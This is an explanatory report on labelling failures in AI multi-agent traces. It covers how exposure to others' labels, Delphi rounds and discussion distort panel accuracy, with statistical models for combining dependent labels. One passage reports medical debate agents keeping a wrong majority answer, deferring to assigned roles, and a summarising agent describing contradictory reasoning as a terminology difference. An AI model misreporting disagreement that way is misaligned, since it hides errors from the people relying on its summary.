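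Both points are correct. If Ada, Ben and Cora each use their own estimates to repair a different system, feedback will probably help them. If the team only records the mean, it may gain nothing from feedback, and it loses the more accurate picture of the experts' uncertainty that the blind answers gave.

### When the least accurate people move most

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the mean estimate became more accurate. They put 1,040 online participants into groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone first answered alone, then revised twice. In the equal networks, each person saw the average answer of four others. In the centralised networks, one person was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer. Another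 320 people revised without feedback.

The table gives the error of the group's mean, in standard deviations of the blind answers.

| | Blind | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central answer pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central answer pulled away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No feedback | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 equal networks. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours, the mean would have stayed the same, as it did for Ada and the others. But people with larger errors revised more, even among those who started equally far from their neighbours' average. The correlation was only 0.25, but that was enough to move the mean, which shifts whenever people on one side of it move further than people on the other.

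In the rerun example, suppose Ada moves from 20 to the group's mean of 50, Ben and Dan move halfway to it, and Cora stays at 60. The answers are then 50, 45, 60 and 65. Their mean rises to 55, and its squared error drops from 100 to 25.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this tendency to improve the group's estimate by accounting for how strongly each person resists influence. That could work for guessing games, but it is risky with a panel of colleagues. The most highly cited grant reviewers also revised less than others, so resistance may partly reflect status. A team would want to test, using failures with known causes, whether its experts who resist influence are also the more accurate ones.

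In the centralised networks, whether the group improved depended on one person's estimate. That estimate could help even if it was less accurate than the group's mean. If the mean is 50 and the truth is 60, a central estimate of 80 is further off but still pulls the mean in the right direction. Becker and colleagues also found that accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another, so they could not have picked a reliable central person in advance. Failure analysis depends more on skill than counting candies does, and a lead engineer's estimate may well deserve extra weight, but it will get that weight even when it doesn't deserve it if everyone sees it first.

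### Forecasters who could see the consensus

The clearest evidence of harm to a group's estimate comes from a practical task, forecasting company earnings. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where financial analysts, students and others make these forecasts. Before forecasting, users could open a page showing the current consensus and other people's forecasts. Across 2,147 earnings announcements, users who had opened the page gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the consensus was less accurate.

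In the identity, the average individual error fell, but the variance fell by more. An early forecaster's mistake spreads to everyone who follows the consensus, and later forecasts no longer cancel it out.

Users chose whether to open the page, and perhaps those with little to contribute opened it more often. Da and Huang therefore worked with Estimize to hide the information from randomly selected users for randomly selected stocks. These blind forecasts were individually less accurate than matched forecasts from users who could see everything, but their consensus was more accurate.

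After forecasting blind, the selected users could see the page and revise. The blind consensus was significantly better than the revised one for ten of the 13 stocks in the pilot, worse for two, and tied for one. Thirteen stocks is a small sample, but the results convinced Estimize to hide the consensus from everyone starting in November 2015. Its consensus forecasts became more accurate over the following year.

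Influential users, such as those whose forecasts others viewed most, were no more accurate than the rest. When they forecast above the current consensus, the final consensus tended to rise.

### One summary or several separate answers

What the group sees matters, as well as who sees it. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions. Participants answered each question once, after seeing earlier answers, so the setup is closer to people answering in turn than to a group revising its answers over repeated rounds. Some participants saw a running summary, which for numerical questions was the median so far. Others saw the three latest answers or three of the most confident ones.

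Only the running summary made a significant difference, and for numerical answers its effect depends on how accuracy is measured. The group's median was more accurate than 66% of individual blind answers when people saw nothing of each other's answers, and 63% when they saw the running median. But the median's average relative error was smaller with the summary, at 19% rather than 22%. Perhaps the summary prevented some very bad group answers while making many others slightly worse.

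When the first three answers to a question happened to be poor, groups that saw three separate answers recovered, but groups that saw the running summary did not. A single number hides disagreement, whereas someone who sees three conflicting numbers can at least tell that the question is open.

Jayles and Kurvers tested the same contrast in *Exchanging small amounts of opinions outperforms sharing aggregated opinions of large crowds*. In their study, 216 people answered, saw between one and eleven other estimates, either separately or only as a geometric mean, and answered again. Individuals improved by similar amounts in both cases, but the group's median improved only when people saw the separate estimates.

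That improvement occurred because people who saw separate estimates gave more weight to numbers higher than their own, and most had started too low. The same habit would have worsened the estimates of a group that had started too high.

### Where the group starts

Several of these results therefore depend on the direction of the group's first error. In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) modelled the Zurich experiment by assuming that people are drawn both to the group's arithmetic mean and to their own first answer. The geometric mean always rises in this model, so influence helps if that mean starts well below the truth and harms if it starts above. If it starts just below, a little influence helps, but a lot makes the mean overshoot. They conclude that whether influence is good or bad for a group is an "ill-defined" question.

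In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. Group means were more accurate under equal influence when the first answers were spread fairly evenly around their centre, and under unequal influence when a few answers were far higher than the rest.

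That sounds odd until one looks at an example. With estimates of 10, 10, 10 and 210 hours and a true cost of 12, the plain mean is 60. Now give one randomly chosen expert an extra third of the weight:

group estimate = (1/3) × that expert's answer + (2/3) × 60.

Three times out of four this gives 43.3, which is closer to 12, and the fourth time it gives 110. Unequal influence therefore gives the closer estimate more often, which is how Almaatouq and colleagues define success in their model, but its average squared error is larger (about 3,137 against 2,304). A team can avoid this risk by taking the median, which is 10.

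For failure analysis, this suggests treating bounded and unbounded numbers differently. Shares and confidence ratings cannot exceed 100%, so one extreme answer has a limited effect on their mean. Estimates of cost, lost hours or affected users can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so displaying their mean may mislead everyone who sees it.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is a controlled way to give experts each other's answers. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described it in 1963, and it grew out of military research on forecasting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator shares the answers, and the experts revise their own, often more than once. They don't have to argue face to face, so a loud or senior member has less chance to dominate. Almaatouq and colleagues class it as a method that gives experts relatively equal influence, in contrast to open discussion.

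For the museum run, Ada, Ben and Cora could each divide 100 points of responsibility among the three components. If each expert gives all 100 points to a different component, every component has a mean of about 33 but a median of 0. Medians may not add up to 100, although means always do. The coordinator can avoid having to choose between them by showing all three answers.

In the trials that Rowe and Wright reviewed in 1999, Delphi panels were generally more accurate than separate individuals, but the results were inconsistent. Panels received different feedback in different studies, so it is hard to say what worked. In many studies, panels also answered several times while the separate individuals answered only once, so some of the benefit could have come from thinking again.

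Becker and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of second thoughts from the effect of feedback. People who revised without feedback reduced their individual error from 1.00 to 0.97 standard deviations, while people in equal networks reduced theirs from 0.99 to 0.76. Second thoughts therefore explain only a small part of the gain in that task.

Rounds after the second may add little. Guessing a proportion is perhaps the closest laboratory task to dividing responsibility. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a 100-point scale.

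Delphi does not prevent the convergence that Lorenz and colleagues observed, since their students also worked separately and knew only each other's numbers. A panel that closely agrees after three rounds may have pooled its knowledge or settled on its first average, and nobody can tell which without the first-round answers.

### Categories have no average

If Ada blames the planner at step 1 and Cora blames the verifier at step 3, no component is halfway between their answers. Averaging the step numbers gives step 2, but that would blame the search agent, which neither of them named.

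The identity still holds if each label counts as 1 for the chosen component and 0 for the others, which makes the mean the soft label. In the panel of ten, six experts blame the planner, three blame the search agent and only Cora blames the verifier. If Cora is right, summing over the three components gives an average individual squared error of 1.8 and a variance of 0.54, so the soft label's squared error is 1.26. The soft label has a smaller error than the average expert, but a team that has to pick one component will still pick the planner.

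Now the experts see these totals, and the three who blamed the search agent switch to the planner. Both answers are wrong, so the average individual error stays at 1.8. The variance falls to 0.18, and the soft label's error rises to 1.62. The four experts in the rerun example at least became more accurate on average when they moved towards their mean. Moving to the most popular category improves average accuracy only if that category is right.

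Accurate people tend to resist influence, but that may not help either. In the psychologist Asher Koriat's experiments with two-option questions, confident people were more often right on questions that most people got right, but more often wrong on questions that most people got wrong. If a failure misleads most of a panel, the experts with the correct label may be the least confident and the first to give it up.

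Simoiu and colleagues' results are clearer for categories than for numbers. When participants saw the most popular answers so far, the group's most common answer was right on 67% of questions, compared with 72% when they saw no one else's answers.

A form that asks for shares of responsibility gives experts back some room to change their answers partway. Cora can lower the verifier's share from 80% to 60% after seeing the panel's answers, and the team will still have a record that she thinks the verifier was mostly to blame.

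## Discussion and adjudication

In a discussion, unlike a round of feedback, experts also hear the reasons for each other's answers. If Ada points out the date on the blog page, Ben has good reason to reconsider. But Ben may also give in because Ada argues well or the meeting has run late, and the recorded label would be the same in either case.

Many published collections of AI failures rely on discussion among experts because a test set usually needs one answer per trace. Their builders often report that the experts reached consensus, but the value of that consensus depends on what the experts did before the discussion.

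### How two collections reached one label per trace

For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues divided the 184 failure logs equally among three experts. Each expert named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained the choice in writing, and marked the label as certain or uncertain. All three then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded. In a final round, each expert read another's labels, and the experts discussed any discrepancy and relabelled the log if necessary. The annotation took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log.

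The experts marked between 16.7% and 26.3% of their labels as uncertain, depending on the expert and the kind of system. When they voted on each other's uncertain cases, the disagreement rate between two experts ranged from 9.1% to 50.0%. Each expert had only about a dozen such cases, so a few votes could change these rates a lot.

The experts were certain about roughly four fifths of the logs, and those logs skipped the discussion round. One expert labeled each of them blind, and a second expert saw that label while checking it. These logs therefore have no second blind label, so nobody can calculate alpha for them. The procedure also assumes that experts know when a colleague would disagree. Ada could be certain that the planner caused the museum failure, and Cora equally certain that the verifier did. Whichever of them received the log would have marked the label as certain, and the log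 would have skipped discussion.

Chen and colleagues used nearly the same three rounds for TraceElephant, their collection of 220 failed runs. They also measured agreement before the discussion and found an alpha of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the decisive step. After the discussion, the annotators agreed on every label.

Chen and colleagues write that they distributed the traces evenly among the three annotators, but calculating alpha requires at least two labels per trace. Some traces must therefore have labels from at least two annotators. This fits the rule for the second round, which covered every trace that "at least one annotator" had marked as uncertain. The paper does not report how many traces the annotators shared.

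The precision of alpha depends on the number of shared traces. If two annotators labelled each shared trace, and two step labels drawn at random would almost never match, an alpha of 0.64 means that the annotators disagreed on about 36% of the shared traces. With 220 shared traces, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.58 to 0.70. With 30, it would run from 0.47 to 0.81, a range that includes both values at which Krippendorff would discard the labels and values at which he would rely on them. Chen and colleagues also don't specify whether choosing a neighbouring step counted as partial agreement, which can change alpha greatly.

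### Clearer categories or a shared habit

Experts can also use discussion to improve the label form. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* for MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems. They drafted the list from more than 150 traces, and three annotators tried it on five of them. Agreement was poor (kappa of 0.24), so the annotators rewrote, split, merged, added and deleted categories until they agreed on which failures each of the five traces contained. They then labelled new traces with the revised list.

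| Test | Traces | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, draft categories | 5 | 0.24 |
| Round 2, rewritten categories | 5 new ones | 0.92 |
| Round 3, same categories | 5 new ones | 0.84 |
| Two systems not used to develop the list | Further new ones | 0.79 |

The paper's headline kappa of 0.88 equals the average of rounds 2 and 3. This average is a fair way to describe the finished categories, but it is based on ten traces.

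Using new traces was a good decision, because the annotators could not rely on remembering the answers they had settled on. The jump from 0.24 to 0.92 is probably too large to be luck, even with so few traces, which suggests that something about the annotators or the form had changed.

The new definitions may have been clearer, so that anyone who read them would label the traces in much the same way. Or the three annotators, who spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, may have learned one another's thinking, including some unwritten rules. Under either explanation, the same three people would agree on new traces. The agreement score of 0.79 on two unseen systems, with the categories frozen, shows that agreement was not limited to the systems the annotators had discussed. But it can't show whether clear definitions or shared habits produced the agreement unless new people did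 the labelling, and Cemri and colleagues don't say that they did.

The closest thing to an outsider in the study was a language model, OpenAI's o1, which labelled the traces from round 3 using the written definitions. Its kappa with the human annotators was 0.58, and rose to 0.77 when the researchers added worked examples. The examples apparently contained something useful that the definitions lacked. This is weak evidence about human outsiders, because examples often help a model even when the instructions are clear, and a person with experience of AI agents might have needed fewer of them.

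Discussion can also raise agreement by narrowing the question. Cemri and colleagues removed inefficiency from their list, MAST, to concentrate on whether the system completed its task. In one trace, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to retrieve ten songs from a playlist, although a single action could have retrieved them all. Annotators who use MAST cannot disagree about how to classify that waste, because the list leaves it out. That may be a sensible choice, but kappa measures only agreement, so it does not reflect the information lost.

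A labeling habit that annotators share matters more when a small group's labels guide a large project. In the published version, Cemri and colleagues describe more than 1,600 annotated traces and use a language model to make annotation on that scale possible. If the human annotators share an unusual view of some failure, the model can learn it from their examples and repeat it across the whole collection.

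In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out whole research projects, from the first idea to the written report. They refined their failure categories over five rounds. Three experts separately labelled a sample of 50 runs, revised the list of failures, and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the final round, which is high for a list of 45 failure patterns. But if the experts relabelled the same 50 runs in each round, part of the agreement would come from remembering earlier discussions. Fei and colleagues also warn that experts could more easily agree that an agent's code contradicted its report than that the agent had reasoned too shallowly.

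Some of the rules that came out of this work strongly affect the results. The automatic judge that labelled all 800 runs gives an agent no credit for noticing a flaw in its own work unless the agent then corrects it. Fei and colleagues call this failure "uncorrected self-awareness", and it was the most common of the 45, affecting 660 runs. Other experts might reasonably give some credit for honesty, and a different failure might then be the most common. At least the rule is written down, so outsiders can see it, apply it, or reject it, which they couldn't do with a habit known only to the original annotators.

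### Physicians who agreed with their partners

A better test compares people who took part in separate discussions. A medical study from 2000 did this with a task that closely resembles failure attribution. Thirteen board-certified physicians completed 741 reviews of 95 hospital records. The patients had suffered severe adverse events, such as kidney failure or dangerously low potassium. The physicians judged how far medical care had caused the event and the quality of the care leading up to it.

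Each physician first rated the record alone. Pairs of physicians then met to clear up factual discrepancies and discuss their differences, and each physician rated the record again. The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between records that the physicians agree on. They calculated it between partners and between physicians from different pairs.

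| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the event, within pairs | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the event, between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, within pairs | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion hardly increased agreement between physicians from different pairs, even though it appeared to work very well when only partners were compared.

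Only agreement between separate pairs of experts measures reproducibility, because the people who will use a label did not take part in the discussion that produced it. Two partners who give the same answer after talking may have found the answer the record supports, or they may have compromised. A separate pair should tend to reach an answer that the record supports, but a compromise that depends on who was talking will usually differ from one pair to the next.

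A simple calculation shows where the extra agreement went. Divide the variation in ratings into a part that all physicians share (R), a part that only partners share (P), and a part that belongs to one individual (I). These add up to 1, and

between-pair reliability = R,

within-pair reliability = R + P.

For whether care caused the event, the reliabilities give these shares:

| | R, shared by all | P, shared by partners only | I, individual |
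|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| After discussion | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Discussion reduced the individual share by 25 percentage points. Only 4 of those points became agreement with physicians in general, and the other 21 became agreement between partners. For ratings of quality of care, the individual share fell by 23 points, of which 3 became agreement with physicians in general and 20 became agreement between partners.

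Under the same model, a hospital would get more reproducible answers by averaging blind ratings from two physicians in different pairs. For whether care caused the event, the reliability of that average would be

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64/2) ≈ 0.53.

Averaging two partners' ratings after their discussion would give

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.31 + 0.29/2) ≈ 0.47.

Even before they discussed a record, partners agreed with each other more than with other physicians. The researchers suggest that people who work in pairs learn to be consistent with each other. The MAST annotators may also have developed shared habits. They labelled new traces separately and blind in rounds 2 and 3, but they had already spent hours discussing other traces.

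A team labelling AI traces may get better results than the physicians did, because the physicians relied heavily on professional judgment, whereas a written definition of the decisive step gives separate groups a common standard. The study also had no known correct answers, so it can't rule out that discussion improved some pairs' judgments. But if discussion had moved most pairs toward the truth, the pairs should also have moved closer to each other, and they barely did.

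### When discussion helps

Discussion improved accuracy in a 2018 experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, who asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the individual answers. Combining the answers of only four groups, or 20 people, gave a more accurate result than averaging the answers of the thousands who had answered alone.

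This is strong evidence against banning discussion, but it doesn't show that one panel's consensus is reliable. The groups talked separately, so one group's mistake could cancel another's. A team with a single panel of three experts has no other group to cancel the panel's mistakes. Even a team with several panels could only count their votes, because failure labels can't be averaged.

The type of question probably mattered too. Someone who knows roughly how tall each floor is can help a group estimate a tower's height, but no similar fact settles whether a verifier should always consult a second source. Discussion should therefore help most when experts have missed different parts of the trace, and least when they disagree about what a component should do.

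Whoever speaks first may also sway the others. Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. After reviewers had written their own reviews, the researchers asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion of some papers and the most negative reviewer to start it for others. If the first speaker had a strong influence, the conference should have accepted more of the papers whose discussions a positive reviewer started. The researchers found no evidence that it did.

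This result limits how far the findings on cascades apply to discussions. These reviewers had already written down their opinions and reasons, which may have protected them from the first speaker's influence, whereas Ben reads Ada's label in a spreadsheet before he has formed an opinion. The trial did not test whether discussion makes reviewers agree with each other more than with an outside group, as happened with the physicians. A panel can settle on a compromise that outsiders might not share, no matter who speaks first.

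### AI panels that lose the right answer

A team that uses language models as annotators can also have them discuss cases, perhaps hoping that debate will catch mistakes. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six systems in which models discuss medical questions, often in the roles of different specialists. They ran 14,400 cases and used an automatic auditor to check the discussions for ten kinds of failure.

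In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view instead of re-examining the evidence. In 28.76%, the system accepted a claim because of the role assigned to the speaker, such as "radiologist", without checking it against the case. In 5.11%, a correct minority view appeared during the discussion but the system kept the wrong majority answer. In one of these cases, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but two others read them as normal and the system adopted their reading.

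The 5.11% figure understates how often a correct minority loses, because its denominator includes cases with no correct minority. The rate was below 4% in the first round and between 17% and 19% in the second and third. Some of this increase probably comes from selection. If a system stops when its agents agree, only disputed cases reach later rounds, and those are more likely to contain a correct minority. The figures therefore don't prove that longer discussion makes the outcome of a given case worse. But discussion is supposed to resolve disputed cases, and the systems often resolved them incorrectly.

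Agents could also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In one case, three specialist agents chose the same option using contradictory rules for judging how far a cancer had spread. The agent that wrote the summary described the contradiction as a difference in terminology. Failure labels can hide the same problem. Ada and Ben might both blame the search agent, Ada because it ignored the date and Ben because it should have opened another website. The developers would see matching labels even though the two experts had different repairs in mind.

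The exact rates are uncertain because the auditor made mistakes. Medical experts checked 200 failures it had reported and judged 48 to be false alarms. They also checked 200 cases in which it had reported no failure and found six failures it had missed. Zhu and colleagues studied models answering medical questions, so the rates may not carry over to human experts reading traces. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a debate among models as several independent opinions.

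### Errors that nobody disputes

Having another reviewer adjudicate avoids some of these problems, because the first annotators don't have to persuade each other. But teams usually send the reviewer only the disagreements. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph*, also had a person check a few cases on which the annotators agreed.

Both annotators were language models. GPT-5.5 labelled runs that had not received a perfect score, and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately labelled 379 of them. For each run, they judged whether there was a fault in an agent's own work, in the information agents passed to each other, and in the group's decisions. The models disagreed on 105 of the 1,137 judgments for those 379 runs.

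| Outcome of human review for the 105 disagreements | Judgments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's label was right | 69 |
| Gemini's label was right | 26 |
| Neither label was right | 6 |
| Still unresolved | 4 |

The reviewer also looked at ten runs on which the models had agreed about all three kinds of fault. Of the resulting 30 judgments, the reviewer confirmed 28 and corrected two.

A 93% confirmation rate suggests that any one agreed label is probably right, but there were far more agreements than disagreements. If 2 in 30 of the 1,032 agreed judgments were wrong, there would be about 69 errors among them. Review of the disagreements found that GPT-5.5 was wrong 32 times. Most of GPT-5.5's labeling errors would then be in the agreed cases, which adjudication normally skips.

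This estimate is very rough because it rests on only 30 judgments. The true error rate could plausibly lie between 1% and 22%, which would mean between 8 and 228 errors. Runs on which the models agreed about everything may also have been easier than average, and a reviewer may hesitate to overturn a label that two annotators share. Even so, reviewing those ten runs gave the team some evidence of how often agreed labels are wrong, which it could not have obtained by reviewing only the disagreements.

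### Reading a unanimous label

Who&When and TraceElephant both required the experts to discuss uncertain cases until everyone agreed. If experts always continue until they agree, then

P(unanimous | label is right) = P(unanimous | label is wrong) = 1.

Unanimity on the final label is therefore no evidence that the label is right. The discussion may well have improved the label, but the team would have to show this another way, such as by testing the panel on failures with known causes.

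Unanimity among blind labels is different, because the experts could have disagreed. In the earlier example with three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time, unanimous blind labels are right 98.5% of the time, while two-to-one majorities are right only 80% of the time. If the experts discuss the split cases and always settle on the majority's answer, every label becomes unanimous. A team that keeps only the final labels then can't tell which are 98.5% likely to be right and which are only 80% likely.

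A unanimous label after discussion shows that nobody on the panel still objected after hearing the others' reasons. This makes some mistakes less likely, such as a label based on a misread web page date. Who&When also includes written explanations, which let readers check the reasoning.

Agreement within one panel does not show that another panel would choose the same label. In the MAST approach, Cemri and colleagues trace a failure to its origin even when a verifier later misses it. In the TraceElephant approach, Chen and colleagues hold the verifier responsible if catching the error was its job. Panels trained on these approaches could each label the museum run unanimously, with the MAST panel blaming the planner and the TraceElephant panel blaming the verifier. Developers who received only one panel's labels would not know about the other answer.

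## Combining labels that are not independent

Majority vote and Dawid–Skene assume that each expert labeled without seeing the others' labels. If Ben and Cora saw Ada's label before writing theirs, these methods count part of her evidence two or three times. To correct for this, a team needs information that the labels don't contain, such as who saw whose label.

### What a copied label is worth

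Suppose again that the planner and the search agent cause failures equally often, and that each expert is right 80% of the time, whichever one caused the failure. Each blind "planner" label multiplies the odds that the planner was the cause by 4, so three of them give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1.

Now suppose Ada labels first, and Ben and Cora each see only Ada's label. Each of them repeats it with probability c, the copying rate, and otherwise judges the trace afresh. If c is 0.5, Ben agrees with Ada with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when Ada is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 when Ada is wrong. Ben's agreement therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Cora's does the same, and the three labels together give

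4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 to 1.

If Ben and Cora always copy, their labels add nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Disagreement works differently, because Ben can contradict Ada only when he has not copied. For an expert with accuracy p,

weight of agreement = (c + (1 − c)p) / (c + (1 − c)(1 − p)),

weight of dissent = (1 − c)p / ((1 − c)(1 − p)) = p / (1 − p).

The copying rate cancels out of the second line, so a dissenting label from Ben keeps its full weight of 4 to 1 however often he copies, unless he always copies and so never dissents.

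| Ada, Ben, Cora | Odds for the planner, all blind | Odds for the planner, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, planner, planner | 64 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Planner, planner, search agent | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Planner, search agent, search agent | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |

With more experts, the majority can choose the less probable label. Suppose four colleagues see Ada's "planner" label, and two agree with it while two write "search agent". The planner wins the vote 3 to 2, but the odds for the planner are 4 × 1.5² / 4² = 9 to 16, so the search agent is 64% probable.

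All this assumes that Ben copies at random. His dissent is stronger evidence than 4 to 1 if he contradicts a visible label only when he is sure, and weaker if he likes to disagree.

### Dawid–Skene on copied labels

In this example, copying leaves every expert's accuracy at 80%, but it changes how often they agree. Ada now agrees with each of Ben and Cora on 84% of failures, while Ben and Cora agree with each other on 76%.

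Dawid–Skene has to explain those rates without copying. Let r be the rate of agreement between two experts minus their rate of disagreement, which gives 0.68 for each pair that includes Ada and 0.52 for Ben and Cora. If the experts were conditionally independent, r for Ada and Ben would equal (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1), and likewise for the other pairs. Solving for Ada's accuracy gives

(2p_A − 1)² = 0.68 × 0.68 / 0.52 ≈ 0.889, so p_A ≈ 0.97.

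The same equations put Ben and Cora at 0.86. The model therefore overrates all three experts, and it overrates Ada most because the others copied her. It would give a unanimous "planner" label odds of about 1,300 to 1, which implies fewer than one error in a thousand. The true odds are 9 to 1, so one unanimous label in ten is wrong.

The correct rule for this panel is also a weighted vote, but it ranks the experts in the opposite order. Ada's label should multiply the odds by 1.5, and Ben's and Cora's by about 2.45 each. These factors reproduce the last column of the table. Ada's vote counts least because her colleagues' labels already reflect much of the information in hers.

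*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas of this kind for three medical tests, showing how the model estimates the tests' accuracy from their agreement. The paper states plainly that these estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails.

### The effective number of annotators

A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of how much evidence a dependent panel provides. If n annotators' errors each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. For m independent annotators it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of annotators,

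m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In the copying example, the correlation between Ada's errors and each colleague's is c, or 0.5. Ben's and Cora's errors have a correlation of c², or 0.25, because copying makes them match only when both copy Ada. The mean of the three pairwise correlations is 0.42, so the three experts are worth about 1.6 independent ones. If ρ stays the same as a panel grows, the effective number of experts cannot exceed 1/ρ.

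This number applies to a plain average, and a better rule can sometimes get a more accurate answer from the same labels. Suppose a hundred experts see Ada's label and each copies it half the time. About 90 will agree with her if she is right, and about 60 if she is wrong. A majority vote sides with Ada either way, so it is right 80% of the time, no better than Ada alone. But a team that knows the copying rate can treat about 60 agreements as strong evidence that Ada was wrong.

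To calculate ρ, the team also has to know which labels were errors. It can't use the correlation between the labels themselves, because good experts agree whenever they are right.

### Why a good fit proves little

The Dawid–Skene estimates above are badly wrong, yet they fit the copied labels perfectly. As with the 20 failures earlier, there are three experts and two causes, so the model has seven unknowns and the labels provide only seven free frequencies, which leaves none to test the assumption of independence.

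Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because they often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no way to find out who really has it. In 1985, Vacek described dependence between two tests with a covariance term. As Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, set it out,

P(both tests positive | disease) = S₁S₂ + cov,

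where S₁ and S₂ are the tests' sensitivities, the probabilities that each detects the disease when it is present. For Ada and Ben on planner failures, this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.72.

Dendukuri and Joseph applied their methods to a study of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who had two tests for a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive for 40 of them and a blood test for 125. The infection rate would be 25% if the stool examination was perfect and 77% if the blood test was. The results are also consistent with everyone being infected and both tests missing cases. The researchers had to use doctors' prior knowledge of the tests to choose between these explanations. They warn that with fewer than four tests, the answer depends heavily on that prior knowledge, even in a very large sample.

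Adding annotators helps only to a limited extent. Four annotators and two causes give 15 free frequencies, and the Dawid–Skene model uses nine, which leaves six. Estimating a separate covariance for each of the six pairs of annotators under each cause would take 12. Albert and Dodd (2004) studied the same problem with diagnostic tests in the role of annotators. In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, they showed that with few tests, models with different dependence structures may fit too similarly to tell apart. Choosing the wrong structure can still bias the estimated error rates. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, two common structures are typically very hard to distinguish even with ten tests, although they lead to substantially different estimates.

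The two experts who agree more than a model predicts may not be the two who influenced each other. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504 situations with four diagnostic tests, where only tests 1 and 2 were dependent on each other. They fitted a model that assumed independence and checked which pairs had correlation the model didn't explain. The check flagged tests 1 and 2 in 12.1% of datasets and tests 3 and 4 in 64.9%.

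A likely reason is that the model had already accounted for the extra agreement between tests 1 and 2 by overrating them. It then underrated tests 3 and 4, so their ordinary agreement looked suspicious. If Ada and Ben copy each other in a panel of four, this check could lead the team to accuse Cora and Dan of copying instead.

Dependence isn't always present, though. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between different laboratory methods for identifying a gene variant. When researchers have reason to suspect that particular tests are dependent, allowing for this may reduce precision only slightly. In simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a model that linked blood tests of a similar type lost very little precision. A team that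 records who saw whose label likewise knows which experts to link before it looks at any agreement rates.

### Building exposure into the model

The most direct remedy is to replace the part of Dawid–Skene that describes an exposed label. If expert j saw label s, the probability of writing label l when the true cause is k becomes

P(l | k, s) = cⱼ × [l = s] + (1 − cⱼ) × θⱼ(l | k),

where [l = s] is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise, and θⱼ is the expert's confusion matrix when working blind. A blind label keeps its ordinary probability, θⱼ(l | k). The likelihood is still a product, but each later label now depends on the label its author saw.

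Expectation–maximisation can then treat copying as another unknown. If Ben agrees with Ada, the probability that he copied her is 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%, when her label is correct, and 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, when it is wrong. His agreements are therefore weaker evidence about his own skill than his disagreements.

Modeling copying works only if the team knows the order of the labels and which ones each expert could see. If Cora saw two different labels, the team also has to decide how likely she is to copy each. The team needs blind labels from the same experts too, because it can't tell a high copying rate from high accuracy using exposed labels alone. In the three-expert example, adding even one copying rate would leave the model with eight unknowns and only seven frequencies to estimate them from.

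Giving exposed labels less weight is simpler, but the discount should apply only to labels that agree with what the expert saw. An agreeing label from Ben has 0.29 of the weight of a blind one, since 4 to the power 0.29 is 1.5. If the team gave every exposed label that weight, and Ben and Cora both contradicted Ada, her label would win by 1 vote to 0.58, even though the odds are 4 to 1 against it.

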